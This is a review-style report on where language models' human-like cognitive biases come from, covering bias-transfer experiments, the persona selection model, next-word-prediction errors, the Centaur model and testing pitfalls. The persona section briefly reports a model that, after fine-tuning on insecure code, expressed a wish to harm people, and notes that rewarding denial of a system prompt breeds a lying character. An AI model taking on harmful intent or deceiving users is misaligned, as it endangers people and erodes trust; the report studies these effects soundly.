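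The researchers trained each of the two base models on its own dataset and on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples. If biases come from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pre-training, models that share a base model should.

They tested 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts. For anchoring, one prompt asked a manager what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The other first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the extra material moved the answer in the direction it moves people. These are the average scores for three of the biases:

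| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect is a change of answer when only the description changes, such as from "90% survival" to "10% mortality". In this table, the framing effect and belief bias depend on the base model and hardly at all on the dataset. Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, depends on the dataset instead.

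To find out which pattern was more common, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a position in space and measured how well the models formed groups. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and 0 for no grouping. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, by dataset 0.028, and at random 0.014. Pre-training therefore mattered more than instruction data, but even 0.104 is a weak grouping. On average, models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same dataset were about 4% closer together than models with different datasets.

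Chance accounts for some of the remaining variation. On status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds. Because the sign changed with the seed, a researcher who trained only one model could have drawn either conclusion about this bias. Grouping by base model also worked better than grouping by dataset for six models that other teams built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

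The paper concludes that cognitive biases come mainly from pre-training. This is reasonable when pre-training is compared with instruction data, but it does not show that the models inherited the biases from people. Both base models learned from human text, yet a believable conclusion made T5 more likely to accept a valid argument and OLMo less likely to accept one. If human text simply passed on human biases, both models should have shown the same bias as people.

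"Pre-training" also covers every difference between OLMo and T5 before the swap, including size, architecture and training text. Training the same architecture on two different collections of text would separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

The method may also have made instruction data look less important than they are. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5's developers had fully trained a version of the model on Flan, and it scored 0.44 on the framing effect and 0.50 on belief bias with valid arguments. The LoRA versions averaged 0.11 and 0.10. The models from other teams were fully fine-tuned, which partly answers this concern.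 However, all the models are small and old by current standards, and the main experiment did not use rewards, so it cannot measure their contribution.

### How instruction tuning can strengthen a bias

An earlier study by the same three researchers and a fourth seems to contradict this conclusion. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that instruction tuning made several biases stronger. One was the certainty effect, which they tested with choices like these:

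| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Second choice | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

The second choice multiplies each chance of winning in the first by four. If u(x) is the value someone places on winning x, and u($0) is zero, the first choice is between 0.2 × u($4,000) and 0.25 × u($3,000), and the second is between 0.8 × u($4,000) and u($3,000). Anyone who prefers the chance of $4,000 in the first should therefore prefer it in the second, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.

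The bias score is the share of answers choosing B in the second kind of problem minus the share in the first. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. For invalid arguments, the belief bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in Mistral and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5. But one version of the decoy effect reversed in T5, with the score falling from 0.02 to −0.18.

The two studies can both be right because the earlier one measured how strong a bias was before and after instruction tuning, while the later one examined what determined the pattern across many biases. The later study distinguishes a latent bias, formed in pre-training, from the observed bias in a model's answers. On this view, instruction tuning gets a model to answer questions properly, which makes a tendency from pre-training visible.

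A base model can score low for reasons other than good judgement. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was, so its choices could not show a bias based on what the options were. Mistral provides more direct evidence that a base model can have a latent bias. When the prompt included a few examples of the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, as high as the instruction-tuned version's, without any further training. However, the other base models' scores stayed low with examples, so a latent bias does not explain every increase after instruction tuning.

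The researchers also scored the models differently, reading the tuned models' written answers but comparing the probabilities that base models gave to each option. They report that applying the same correction to tuned models made little difference in a small check.

The earlier study is also the more useful one on rewards. The certainty score was 0.24 for a GPT-3.5 model with instruction tuning and 0.67 for a later version also trained on human feedback. The increase is consistent with rewards strengthening the bias, but OpenAI did not publish full details of these models, so they may differ in other ways. Rewards also do not always strengthen this bias. When the prompt included one example, GPT-4, which was also trained on human feedback, scored 0.20, compared with 0.43 for the later GPT-3.5 model.

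### The assistant as a character

Base models learn from text by many kinds of people, but a chatbot's replies mostly sound like one person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic. To predict text well, a model has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would say next, so in pre-training it learns to simulate them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose words the user reads. Marks et al. credit earlier writers with the idea.

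If this is right, a chatbot could make a human mistake that does not appear in its training text. A model that has learned what hurried or overconfident people are like could predict how such a character would respond to a new puzzle.

The best evidence comes from fine-tuning that changes more than it was meant to. In one experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the early 1880s. Someone who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, so the training seems to have shifted the model's whole character to that period. In another experiment, training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the prompts in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because doing what a user requests doesn't suggest a malicious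 character.

Measurements inside models support the same conclusion. Strengthening the features that are active when a model processes sarcastic human writing also makes the Assistant sarcastic. Researchers have also found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. It exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

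Marks and colleagues therefore defend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms. They compare it to a character in a story, whose beliefs and motives readers can discuss without attributing them to the paper and ink. Developers should ask what kind of person would give a particular reply, because rewarding that reply makes the Assistant more like that person. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could reward "I can't share that" instead of "I don't have a system prompt", which would encourage a character that lies.

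Some chatbot mistakes look nothing like a person's. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, began its reply with "No" and then corrected itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much the same when asked whether 2027 was next year. Since the sum involves no date, the similar error supports the explanation that models lean towards "no" when a question seems too obvious. One explanation for such unhuman mistakes is that they come from the limits of the underlying model, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will give that mistake to a brilliant chemist in the story.

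This is plausible, but it allows the theory to explain any error. Its proponents can attribute human-like errors to the character and all other errors to the model's failure to portray it. An error therefore supports the theory only if someone predicts beforehand that it will change when the model portrays a different character.

The paper leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. In 88% of completions the coin landed on the side that led to the task it tends to choose, and in 1% it landed on the other side. Across similar prompts, the base model produced the two results about equally often. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's lines as well as the Assistant's.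 The paper also suggests that the theory may become less accurate as companies do more post-training, though it reports no sign of this during 2025.

### Errors that the training task predicts

An older approach starts from the task a model was trained on. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.)

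One test used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also did worse with shifts that are less common on the web. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

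The researchers explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The starting odds are how much more likely one answer is than another as ordinary text, and the coded message is the evidence.

Suppose the correct decoding of a sentence ends "building a bridge of their owl". A model that applied the cipher perfectly would answer "owl", even though "own" is the more likely word. But if the model sometimes misreads letters, the coded letters might favour "owl" by only 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of "own", the wrong answer. If the model improves until the letters favour "owl" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds become 10 to 1 in favour of "owl". The numbers are invented, but they show why a better model should make fewer of these errors and still make them mostly when the correct answer is an unlikely word.

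People correct unlikely sentences too. When participants in a 2013 experiment read "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. This may well reflect a shared statistical problem, since both people and models must interpret imperfect evidence and can use what is usually true to interpret it. McCoy and colleagues note that two systems with the same goal may arrive at similar strategies even if they are built very differently, but they offer this only as a general idea. They tested no people on the ciphers, and they expect that people would depend much less than models on how likely the answer is.

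They also warn against starting by asking whether a model is like a human. Tests designed for people mostly look for mistakes people make, and nobody would normally check whether a person's ability to use a cipher depends on how common the decoded sentence is. They recommend first describing a model's errors in terms of its training, then comparing that description with people.

Someone who can decode a shift of 13 can usually decode a shift of 12, so thinking of the Assistant as a person would not lead anyone to expect GPT-4's failure. The persona selection model can attribute the failure to the underlying model's limits, but only the training task gave reason to expect it. The idea of a nineteenth-century character, however, does suggest that the bird names would affect an answer about the number of states, which next-word prediction alone does not obviously suggest.

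In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason before answering. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words. It got 99.9% of these acronyms right, compared with 100% of ordinary ones, but used far more hidden reasoning on them. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words beginning with "i", the model sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse.

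These results are from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the results do show that training with rewards can reduce an error that comes from next-word prediction without removing the error's pattern.

### Four parts of an outdated answer

The inheritance argument fails at its second step when a model says that Thomas Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain. This was true when people wrote it in 2019, so the model had no human error to copy.

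Even so, each of the four origins could explain some part of the behaviour. The old name, the assumed date, the assertive tone and the refusal of evidence may have different causes and need different remedies:

| Part of the behaviour | Possible origins | Remedy that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact | True statements copied from old text; a statistical preference for frequent names; a persona from an earlier time | Newer or better-balanced text, or current web pages; for a persona, a prompt that places it in the present |
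| The assumed date | Years copied from the training text and example dialogues; a persona who lives when the text was written | A date in the prompt, and examples of assistants that expect time to have passed |
| The assertive tone | The style of reference works; an expert persona; rewards for guessing | Scoring that penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance |
| The refusal of evidence | A persona who would suspect a trick; a poor starting estimate of the date; rewards earned on artificial tests | Training on genuine news from after the cutoff, with rewards for accepting it |

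When a model gives an outdated fact, such as the name of a team's former coach, copied text and a statistical preference probably both contribute. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures in the group mentioned most often online, but only 23% in the group mentioned least. A new coach, like the little-known figures, has few mentions. If 900 documents name the old coach and 100 name the new one, a learner that ignores dates will favour the old name by 9 to 1, whether or not a human wrote the documents.

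An experimenter could test this by training a small model only on thousands of program-generated reports about an invented football league, each correct on its date. If the model still favoured former coaches over current ones, the error could be explained without human mistakes or human characters.

A persona could also explain the old fact, as the 38 states example shows, though it is a less obvious explanation. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it might switch to Bob for that subject. Bob would be telling the truth, although the model could have given the answer as Alice. Similarly, a model might have learned the name of PSG's new coach but give the old one because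 something in the prompt suggests a speaker from 2019. A tester could check this by asking the same question in the style of a 2019 message and in the style of a recent one, with today's date in both. If the model gave the new name only in the recent style, describing an up-to-date speaker in the prompt could help. If it never gave the new name, it would need newer text.

Van Adrichem and colleagues showed that shifting the years in the example dialogues can change which year a model says it is. In that case, the model copies the year from post-training rather than pre-training. A persona could explain why a model with no date in its prompt doesn't allow for the time since its training. Human characters usually know what year it is, and none of them has a knowledge cutoff. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, particularly to teach traits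 that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable without a lasting memory. Expecting one's knowledge to be out of date would be another such trait.

The assertive tone could come from encyclopedias and news reports, which state most facts without hedging, or from tests that reward guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe. A developer could test these explanations by post-training one base model twice, penalising wrong answers in only one version. If that version hedged more but still gave Tuchel as the most likely coach, the rewards would explain the tone but not the choice of Tuchel.

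Copying from training text is a poor explanation for the refusal of evidence, since few documents show anyone rejecting genuine news because it comes from the future. A better explanation is that the model is portraying a persona. A sensible person in 2024 who received a newspaper dated 2025 would suspect a joke, and a model portraying that person would say so. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same newspaper and asking it to write the reply of someone who has just woken from a year-long coma. If this character accepted the date and the Assistant did not, the Assistant's supposed situation would be causing the refusal. If both rejected it, rewards or a poor estimate of the date would be more likely causes. Newer training text would not solve the problem, because users will always have news from after the model's cutoff.

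## How comparisons between people and models go wrong

Many comparisons between people and models rely on an argument like this:

1. If the model worked as people do, it would make this error.
2. The model makes this error.
3. Therefore the model works as people do.

A model that does what people do will match human data, including human errors, but something else could also produce those errors. Researchers often write as if a match means that the model must do what people do. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that it underlies many published claims about the brain and artificial neural networks, the type of program that includes language models.

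Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same from the front, one containing clockwork and the other a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the digital clock won't teach you how the clockwork one works.

They also find that researchers treat successes and failures differently. A change to a photograph that people can't see can make an image-recognition network label a panda a gibbon. Researchers usually respond by suggesting better training or a better design. They seldom conclude that the network never worked like human vision, even if they had taken its successes as evidence that it did.

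### When a match is evidence

Guest and Martin object that a match does not prove a shared mechanism, but scientists rarely claim such proof. A match can still make a shared mechanism more probable, though less so if the match would also be likely under a rival explanation.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model judges syllogisms the way people do and a 90% chance that it instead learned typical answers from text. You expect it to accept a particular bad argument with probability 90% under the first explanation and 80% under the second. If it accepts the argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. By Bayes' rule, five independent matches of this kind would raise your 10% to only 17%.

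Now suppose a prediction is 90% likely on the human account and only 10% likely on the rival. Its likelihood ratio is 9, and two independent successes would raise the probability of the human account from 10% to 90%. Two risky predictions are therefore far stronger evidence than five safe ones. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, sets a similar standard, that agreement with the data supports a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. A match can raise the probability of a shared mechanism only if a mismatch would have lowered it, so anyone who excuses every mismatch cannot count the matches as evidence.

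Guest and Martin warn that adding probabilities to an argument doesn't repair its false premises. Justifying the figures of 80% and 10% in this example would require working out what the rival explanation predicts, which many studies of human-like bias never do.

### Centaur

The model Centaur is a good test of how far matching can go. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The collection, Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They then fine-tuned Llama to predict the choices, adding new weights numbering 0.15% of the original weights.

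To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants. They measured its predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what a person actually chose. Centaur averaged 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64% for the actual choice), the original Llama 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

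The comparison favours Centaur somewhat. Its prompt contains a participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt to that person's habits. The researchers fitted each psychological model with one set of parameters for all participants, although some of these models also learn from earlier choices in the session.

Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One was a new version of a task it had been trained on, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the original task, participants choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other, and then look for treasure. Someone who finds treasure after an unusual flight can take the same spaceship again because it led to a reward, or switch to the one that usually goes to that planet. When Centaur simulated participants, it produced both strategies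 and mixtures of them, as people do. The researchers had also kept logical reasoning out of the training data. On a test of it, Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but its score of 1.65 means that it typically assigned a probability of only 19% to a person's actual response.

Critics quickly found experiments where Centaur did not behave like people. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested an early version that Binz's team had released. According to O'Grady's (2025) *Science* news report, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. It could also be made to give reaction times of one millisecond.

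The comparison is unfair as a test of memory because the digits were still in the model's prompt. A person with the list in front of them could also repeat 256 digits. A reaction time that a model writes down is text, not a measurement. But Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in language. The tests are a fair check of that claim, and Centaur failed them.

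*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds two broader criticisms. Psychologists design experiments around particular effects that distinguish one theory from another, and a good average score doesn't show that Centaur reproduces those effects. Suppose 10 of 100 choices in an experiment distinguish two theories. A model that predicts 88 of the other 90 correctly but only one of these 10 is right 89% of the time, yet it fails to reproduce the effect that separates the theories. The second criticism is that successful prediction is not the same as explanation.

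Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to reproduce Centaur's results without its training. For the spaceship task, they gave general-purpose language models retrieved information about the task's structure instead of fine-tuning them. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had offered Centaur's predictions of participants' brain activity as further evidence of likeness, but models without the fine-tuning also predicted that activity well. If several differently trained models fit the data equally well, the fit can't show that any one of them has the human mechanism.

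*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could probably learn to fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues had partly tested this in a study of economic games, where Centaur predicted human players' choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with only 35%. This shows that Centaur, once trained on human choices, is better at predicting human patterns, but the same method might still work on non-human data. To test that, a researcher could fine-tune Llama on ten million choices generated by simple programs with clearly non-human strategies. If the resulting model predicted those choices as well as Centaur predicts people's, success at this kind of fitting would not depend on any prior likeness to people.

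Binz and colleagues' best defence is that Centaur can be useful without being an explanation. Their paper describes turning it into a unified theory of cognition as a next step, and Binz told *Science* that researchers could use it to try out experiments before running them on people. The team also used it to improve an explanation of how people choose between two products rated by four experts. They started with a rule generated by the language model DeepSeek-R1, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original study's explanations but worse than Centaur. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted and found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, which fitted as well as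 Centaur and was simple enough to understand. Centaur helped them find this explanation, and could have done so even if its own mechanism were nothing like a person's.

### Old puzzles and new numbers

Many comparisons use famous problems whose answers appear in textbooks. A witness says that the taxi in a night-time accident was blue. In that city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue? Many people say 80%, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. The right answer is:

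(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

*Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who later worked on Centaur, gave GPT-3 problems like this one. GPT-3 was approximately right where people usually go wrong, but it did drastically worse after minor changes to the problems. It had probably learned some of the answers from its training data.

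This is contamination, and it can make a model look either more or less human. Textbooks print the right answer together with the usual mistake, so a model could copy either. Changing the numbers helps to identify the source. Suppose only 10% of taxis are blue and the witness is right 70% of the time:

| What produces the answer | Original problem | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 41% | 21% |
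| Trusting the witness, as many people do | 80% | 70% |
| Copying the textbook's right answer | 41% | 41% |
| Copying the textbook's example of a mistake | 80% | 80% |

The original problem cannot distinguish a human-like bias from a copied mistake. The changed problem can.

Details that don't affect the logic of a problem can still change a model's answer. Bowen Jiang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the Linda problem, in which people judge an outspoken woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Replacing the name Linda with another changed how often the models of the time answered correctly. The researchers called this token bias, after the pieces of text, or tokens, that a model processes. A person might also recognise Linda from a psychology course, but someone who understood the problem could solve it with any name.

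In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding reported a newer example of the same weakness. They replaced the task description with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur often still chose the answer that had been right in the original experiment, whereas a person would have chosen A. Centaur's training may explain this. The instructions in Psych-101 describe the tasks that participants did, so Centaur could learn to predict their choices from other parts of the text and never had to handle instructions that conflicted with the usual answer.

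New wording reduces contamination, but it's hard to say how different a question must be to avoid it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that if only the characters' names in a familiar test are changed, a model may still be able to rely on text from its training. But people also benefit from familiar content and wording, so requiring a model to succeed without them would hold it to a stricter standard than people.

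### Unequal preparation

A comparison can also go wrong when people get help that models don't. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "are" belongs with "keys" and "holds" belongs with "man". Earlier research found that language models were worse than people at matching verbs to nouns in sentences with several clauses like "that the man near the cabinets holds" nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models were given only the test sentences.

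Andrew Lampinen, who led the study of content effects described earlier, repeated the test after giving large models a short prompt with some examples, which was much less preparation than the people had received. The models then did better than the people, and could handle sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. Much of the original difference between people and models could therefore have come from practice.

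Translating a task into text can give the model help that people don't get. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, people look at a grid of shapes and choose the one that completes the pattern. Taylor Webb and colleagues converted such puzzles into grids of digits for language models, which did about as well as people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use this study in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* to show why researchers should check that an adapted task keeps the structure that made the original informative. A person looking at the shapes first has to work out that size and colour matter. If the digits already list size and colour, the model can skip that step. Giving people the same digits would make the comparison fairer.

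The measures also have to match. Shah and colleagues use the term "linking hypothesis" for the rule that connects what a model produces to what people do. A researcher might treat the probability a model gives a word as a measure of how long people take to read it, or the length of a model's written reasoning as a measure of human effort. A model can resemble people on one measure but not on another. It may give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, but answer badly when asked which is grammatical. A study that reports only the measure on which the two match better exaggerates how similar they are.

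### One model is not a crowd

The same model can give different answers depending on the persona its prompt assigns. Leonard Salewski and colleagues told language models to play as children of various ages in a game where the player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The way the models explored the machines changed with the assigned age much as it does with age in real children, although the weights stayed the same. Someone who had used only the prompt for a seven-year-old might have concluded that the model had reached a seven-year-old's stage of development.

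Researchers can check whether a bias depends on the persona in the prompt by running every condition with several personas and with none. If the bias appears with only one persona, they should limit their claim to that persona. Even an ordinary instruction such as "you are a participant in a psychology experiment" can change a model's answers, because the model may have learned from its training text what participants in such experiments usually do.

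A separate problem is that repeated runs of one model may not vary the way answers from different people do. Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, using many runs of the model in place of human participants. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because the answers hardly varied. In one survey, the model described itself as politically conservative 99.6% of the time. When they reversed the order of the options, it described itself as liberal 99.3% of the time, a near-total switch that would not happen in a group of real people.

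A thousand runs can estimate very precisely how one model answers one prompt, but they reveal little about language models in general. Statisticians estimate how much information such clustered answers contain with this formula:

effective number of answers = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a researcher collects 200 answers from each of five models, and half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between models. The 1,000 answers then contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. A researcher who treats them as answers from 1,000 different people will find a statistically significant difference from human participants almost every time, even if it comes from a quirk of one model.

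Averages also hide differences between people. If half of a group always chooses one option and the other half always chooses the other, the average is the same as if everyone tossed a coin. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model reproduces both the average and the differences between people. So Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur simulated both strategies on the spaceship task is stronger evidence than a matching average would be.

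### Failures that do not rule out an ability

All these faults can make a model look too human. People also often make the opposite mistake, concluding from a strange error that the model can't reason at all.

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do under particular conditions. A tired person may misunderstand a sentence but still know English. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should take this distinction seriously, for example by giving both the same constraints. In an earlier experiment, he and Zhenglong Zhou showed people pictures that looked like meaningless patterns but that an image-recognition network had confidently labelled as objects. When people had to choose between the network's label and another, they picked the network's label more often than chance. Part of the apparent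 difference arose because the network has to pick a label from its list, while people can normally say "that's just a pattern".

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied the distinction to language models in 2024. Grzankowski and colleagues report that the two give three reasons why a model might fail at something it is able to do. The task may include extra demands unrelated to the ability, the model may not have enough computation, or some other process inside it may interfere. Counting the letter R in "strawberry" is an example of the first, because a model may receive the word as the three pieces "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than reasoning.

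Millière and Rathkopf also object to the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. Claude's method of adding 36 and 59, described earlier, is not what children learn at school, but only testing it on other sums would show how well it works on them.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner says that critics often compare models with an idealised human. He calls this "anthropofabulation", which means treating people as the standard while exaggerating how well they do. For example, someone may dismiss a model because irrelevant content affects its logical reasoning, without mentioning that it affects people's too. Giving people exactly the same questions avoids this mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan did so and found that people also got many of the questions wrong, so a score below 100% was not enough reason to dismiss a model in their study.

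### The surgeon who is not the mother

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" How is this possible? The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

Language models reliably solve the riddle, but they have also given the same answer to altered versions where it makes no sense, such as one where the mother dies in the crash and another where the surgeon is explicitly a man. Some users concluded that the models merely repeat text they have seen.

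Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, reply that people make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Nobody concludes that these people can't reason or have never understood the story. In both cases, Grzankowski and colleagues suggest, a familiar question leads too quickly to a familiar answer.

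They concede that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle than models are. The two mistakes also differ in how much the person or model has to overlook. In the Moses question, a single wrong name is easy to miss, and the answer "two" is still true of the story. In the altered riddle, the dead mother is central to the problem, and the familiar answer contradicts what the question says. The Moses illusion shows that an isolated failure doesn't necessarily mean a lack of ability, but it doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause.

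### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that the distinction between competence and performance makes it too easy to excuse a model, because any failure could be blamed on the test conditions and no result would count against the claim that the model can reason. They can also argue that people, unlike models, have earned the benefit of the doubt, because we have a great deal of other evidence that people understand stories, and most of that evidence can't come from memorising test answers.

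The psychologist Tomer Ullman made a similar case in 2023 with tests of whether models understand what other people believe. In a standard problem, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly said that Sam would expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still said she would expect chocolate. He argued that researchers should start sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score.

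It is reasonable to give a model's failures more weight than its successes when the successes could have come from familiar text and the failures appear as soon as the text changes. Similarly, a student who gets full marks only on questions from last year's exam has probably memorised the answers. Giving failures more weight is less reasonable when a specific obstacle could explain them and nobody has tried removing it.

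Anyone who blames a model's error on an obstacle should therefore predict that the model will succeed without it. If the model miscounts letters in "strawberry" because the word is split into pieces, it should count correctly when each letter is written separately. If it makes the surgeon mistake because the old riddle interferes, it should succeed when the same family relationships appear in a story about a judge and a defendant. A defender who can't name the obstacle, or who names a new one each time the model fails, hasn't answered the sceptics.

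Some sceptics skip such tests and argue that a model can't have beliefs or reason because it only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues object that this treats next-word prediction as a rival to belief and reasoning. We can describe a person's decision in terms of nerve cells and also in terms of what the person wanted, and the first description doesn't normally make the second false. To show that a model can't reason, sceptics would need to show that predicting the next word is incompatible with reasoning, or that it explains the model's behaviour better. Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing beliefs and knowledge to models only in an undemanding sense, and are much more cautious about consciousness.

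### A fair test of the illusion

The likeness between the altered riddle and the Moses illusion could be tested properly. In 1991, Lynne Reder, whose arithmetic experiments appeared earlier in this report, and Gail Kusbit proposed that people compare a question with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough. The illusion depends on how similar the wrong name is to the right one. Moses, like Noah, is an old man from the Bible, but hardly anyone would be fooled if the question were about Richard Nixon.

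Models might do the same, or they might respond to a familiar sequence of words, whatever name appears in it. These explanations disagree about what happens when the name and the wording change separately:

| | Similar wrong name | Very different wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Both predict many errors | Close-match account: few errors. Familiar-words account: many |
| New wording | Close-match account: many errors. Familiar-words account: few | Both predict few errors |

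The top left cell contains the usual Moses question, which is why it can't settle the matter.

The researchers would write 80 new short legends. In one, an old ferryman called Orrin carries three goats across a river. They would train an open model on the legends and have people study them until both could answer questions about them. Then they would ask how many goats were taken across by Pell, a ferryman from another legend, or by the child queen Issa. At the end, they would check that each person and model knew that Orrin carried the goats, and leave out the questions where they did not, because errors on those could come from not knowing the legend.

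People and models would get the same instructions and the same practice questions, including one with a wrong name, and both could reply that a question contained a mistake. Neither could consult the legends during the test. The researchers would use several models, repeat the test with different personas, and count each model as one participant however many times it answered. They would publish their predictions beforehand.

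Shah and colleagues also recommend comparing a language model with simpler programs. A useful one would be a program that only counts how often one word follows another. If that program made the same pattern of errors as people, finding the pattern in a language model would not be evidence that the model does anything more sophisticated.

Even the right pattern of errors would leave the mechanism uncertain, so the researchers would then vary the suspected cause. They could train one copy of the model on each legend repeated 50 times in the same words, and another copy on 50 different wordings of each. The second copy should make far fewer errors if familiar wording causes them, and about as many if close matches do.

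They could also change the model's internal numbers, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with questions about everyday events. While the model processed a question about Pell, they would replace the numbers that represent him with those for Queen Issa, without changing the question's wording. If the close-match account is right, the model should then detect the mistake. As a control, they would swap in the numbers for another old ferryman, which should make no difference.

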